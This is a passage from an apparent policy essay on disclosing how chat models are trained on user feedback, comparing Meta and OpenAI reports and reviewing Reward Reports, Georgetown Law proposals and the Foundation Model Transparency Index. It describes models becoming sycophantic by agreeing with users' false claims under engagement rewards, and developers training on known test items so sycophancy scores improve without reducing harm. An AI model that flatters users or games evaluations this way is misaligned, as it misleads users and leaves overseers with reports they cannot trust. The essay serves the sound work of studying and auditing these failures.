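| Item | Han and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback sources and shares | Partly: names the source behind each reward model, but not the sizes of the annotators' datasets | Partly: names thumbs ratings as one signal among several, with no shares |
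| Rater instructions and who wrote the prompts | Absent for the annotators | Absent |
| Response rates | Given: hearts on about 0.1% of messages | Absent |
| How labels were built and resampled | Given: heart or no heart, with hearts raised to 10% of a million examples | Absent |
| Reward gap on false claims | Absent | Absent |
| Weights and score scales | Partly: weights and average scores, but no spread within a prompt | Absent |
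| Optimisation pressure | Partly: best of four, about 10,000 steps and a drift penalty of unstated strength | Absent |
| Results with and without each signal, by user group | Partly: three weights on hearts, broken down by use but not by user | Absent: each change "had looked beneficial individually", with no figures |
| Release metrics and who may overrule them | Partly: proposes the heart score as one release check, but names no decision-maker | Partly: lists the kinds of test and explains the launch decision, but gives no thresholds or names |
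| Changes since the last version | Partly: the three test versions differ in one weight, but the paper doesn't track the public product | Partly: names feedback, memory and fresher data "among others" |

Meta's paper gives two items in full and six in part, and omits the other two. OpenAI's post gives none in full and three in part. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Meta's paper describes an experiment and OpenAI's post explains a failure in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's post is also more informative about the launch decision.

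Neither document contains a reward gap on false claims. Meta had the reward models and three finished policies, so it could have measured one with little extra work. It also published no figure for how weak the heart model is at recognising factual answers.

### Existing proposals

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), which predates ChatGPT, proposes a "living document" that records what a system optimises for, why its designers chose that goal and what evidence would show that they were wrong. The designers update it as the system changes. The paper's main criticism of model cards, the standard summaries that developers publish with models, is that each card describes a model at one moment. A series of cards would still omit the designers' expectations and the effects of user feedback. The paper counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a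 kind of reward, and its main worked example is Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3.

Reward Reports suit this problem well because developers use them to record their reasoning in advance. For example, a developer might write that it expects thumbs ratings to identify helpful answers, and that a rise in false agreement would prove it wrong. It could then test that expectation. But the proposal is a general template that also covers traffic control and film recommendations, so it doesn't replace specific measurements such as the reward gap.

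Georgetown Law (2025), written by Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, all former senior officials at US consumer protection agencies, makes recommendations aimed specifically at sycophancy. They want companies to audit training data for "implicit or explicit rewards for agreement or flattery" and publish the results. They want companies that detect sycophancy to publish the specific changes they make to training data, fine-tuning and evaluation. They also want companies to record who authorised each release, and not to reward executives for sycophantic designs that improve retention. The attorneys general's letter a month later included close versions of several of these demands.

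Some of the Georgetown questions would be hard to answer usefully, such as what percentage of training data "rewards agreement, flattery, or emotional reinforcement". For Anthropic's crowdworker data, a company could report the 35.5% of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, the margin of 10.6 points, or a much smaller figure that counts only agreement with users who were wrong. An audit needs to specify which figure to report. The duty to publish changes begins only once a company has detected sycophancy, so a company that never tests for it would have nothing to publish.

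The third effort measures what companies already disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14 each. The fall partly reflects a harder test, since 55 of the items were new and only nine stayed the same. Companies also cooperated less. According to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of contacted companies agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

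Wan and colleagues found that roughly half the companies described their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. Seven listed the abilities they had optimised for during post-training. Eight listed the safety measures they had added during post-training, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well those measures worked.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the reasoning model o3, gives OpenAI zero on the items for the sources of its usage data, its instructions to the people who generate data, its training stages and its training objectives. OpenAI's post about GPT-4o, which followed an embarrassing failure, describes that model's training stages and reward signals in more detail than anything the scorers had for o3, even after a request for transparency.

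A high score wouldn't show how much engagement signals influenced a model either. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta earns the point for usage data by naming three sources, which are Meta AI, Instagram and Facebook. For training objectives, the scorers' example of a satisfactory answer includes the sentence "RLHF aligns model outputs with human preference judgments". A developer that trained mainly on heart reactions could truthfully write the same sentence. All 13 companies earned the point for a change log, but none of the index's 100 items covers reward weights, response rates or a reward gap. The index covers topics from water use to whistleblowers, so this omission is more a limit of scope than a mistake. A few added items would make the index much more useful for judging flattery.

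### Objections to disclosure

Companies have real reasons for secrecy. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data, and that reporting risks could increase a company's liability. A developer might add that its mix of rewards took years to find and that rivals would copy it.

IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything the index covers and stay in business. It earned every point for data, computing and methods, and even itemised the cost of its model. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand such documents, and it has less to hide about what keeps consumers coming back. A better argument for disclosure is that many of the ten items are results. A rival would learn very little about how to build the reward from a published reward gap or the effect of removing thumbs ratings. Weights and full datasets are more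 sensitive, so the case for confidential access to them is stronger.

A developer that knows a test's false claims in advance can train on them. Williams and colleagues found that extra safety data improved scores on standard sycophancy tests but barely reduced the harm. Developers should therefore publish the test method but withhold the prompts, and someone outside the company should write new ones for each release. Developers should also report how far their training data overlap with any public test they use, which no company in the index did adequately.

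Companies can disclose response rates and reward gaps without publishing conversations, and these totals identify no one unless a group is tiny. Reporting results by user group raises a harder privacy problem. To report how a model treats vulnerable users, a company would have to work out which of its users are vulnerable, and that record could itself be misused. Testing with simulated users or study volunteers would avoid most of this problem but would be somewhat less realistic.

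The cost of ablations depends on how many the developer runs. Han and colleagues used 256 Nvidia H100 processors for one to two days per training run on a 70-billion-parameter model, or about 6,000 to 12,000 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, removing one signal and training again would cost roughly $18,000 to $37,000. The same test on a frontier model would cost far more. Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 versions, which is impractical, but removing each change in turn from the final recipe takes only ten. OpenAI already tests many small changes separately before combining them, so some of the results should exist. Disclosure also takes staff time. The index gave companies four weeks to complete their reports, and one declined because its team was too busy.

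Chat models change quickly, so a long report may describe a model that users no longer have, but a short list of changes for each version would have been manageable even for a model updated as often as GPT-4o. The measurements also need to stay comparable. Georgetown Law criticises OpenAI for warning that its future figures on mental health conversations might not be comparable with past ones. If a developer improves its test, it can run the old and new tests side by side for one release.

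The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders can't verify most of what a developer discloses. A company could report a weight of 0.1 for engagement signals and use 0.3. But some items can be checked against one another. Suppose a developer reports a base policy that agrees with false claims 30% of the time, a reward gap of zero and moderate optimisation pressure. If independent tests find 80% agreement in the finished model, the account is incomplete. This wouldn't prove dishonesty, because rare high-scoring answers or a later stage of training could explain the mismatch, but an investigator could use it to decide where to look. Verifying more than this would require inspecting the training records.

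### Public, regulator and auditor access

Public disclosure reaches the most readers, including researchers who may notice what an official would miss. It also lets customers and rival companies compare products. But the developer chooses the wording, and the more a statement could hurt the company in court or in the market, the vaguer it is likely to be.

A regulator with legal powers can demand exact figures and require every company to use the same definitions. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* argues that regulators need the complete specification and the alternatives that designers considered and rejected. If a company had trained a less flattering candidate and rejected it because fewer users came back, a record of that decision would be better evidence of its priorities than any list of weights. However, if the file stays with the regulator, the public has to trust that officials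 have the staff and the will to read it.

Unlike a reader or an official with a file, an independent auditor can run new tests on the reward model itself. There is a partial precedent in OpenAI's decision to give the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit evaluator METR early access to o3, according to Stanford CRFM, although they were testing for dangerous abilities and were not asked to examine rewards. However, auditors whom the company chooses and pays have a reason not to look too hard, and if their report is confidential, it does little for people who can't read it.

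Each of the three kinds of access suits different items. The public could get the feedback sources, rater instructions, response rates, reward gaps, ablation results, release rules and changes, since these reveal little that a rival could copy. The auditor would check those figures, the exact weights and the optimisation pressure against the training records, and would score new false claims with the real reward model. The regulator would receive the full audit, the names of the people who approved the release and the rejected alternatives. The auditor's terms would have to mention the reward explicitly, which the rules for California's child safety audits do not.
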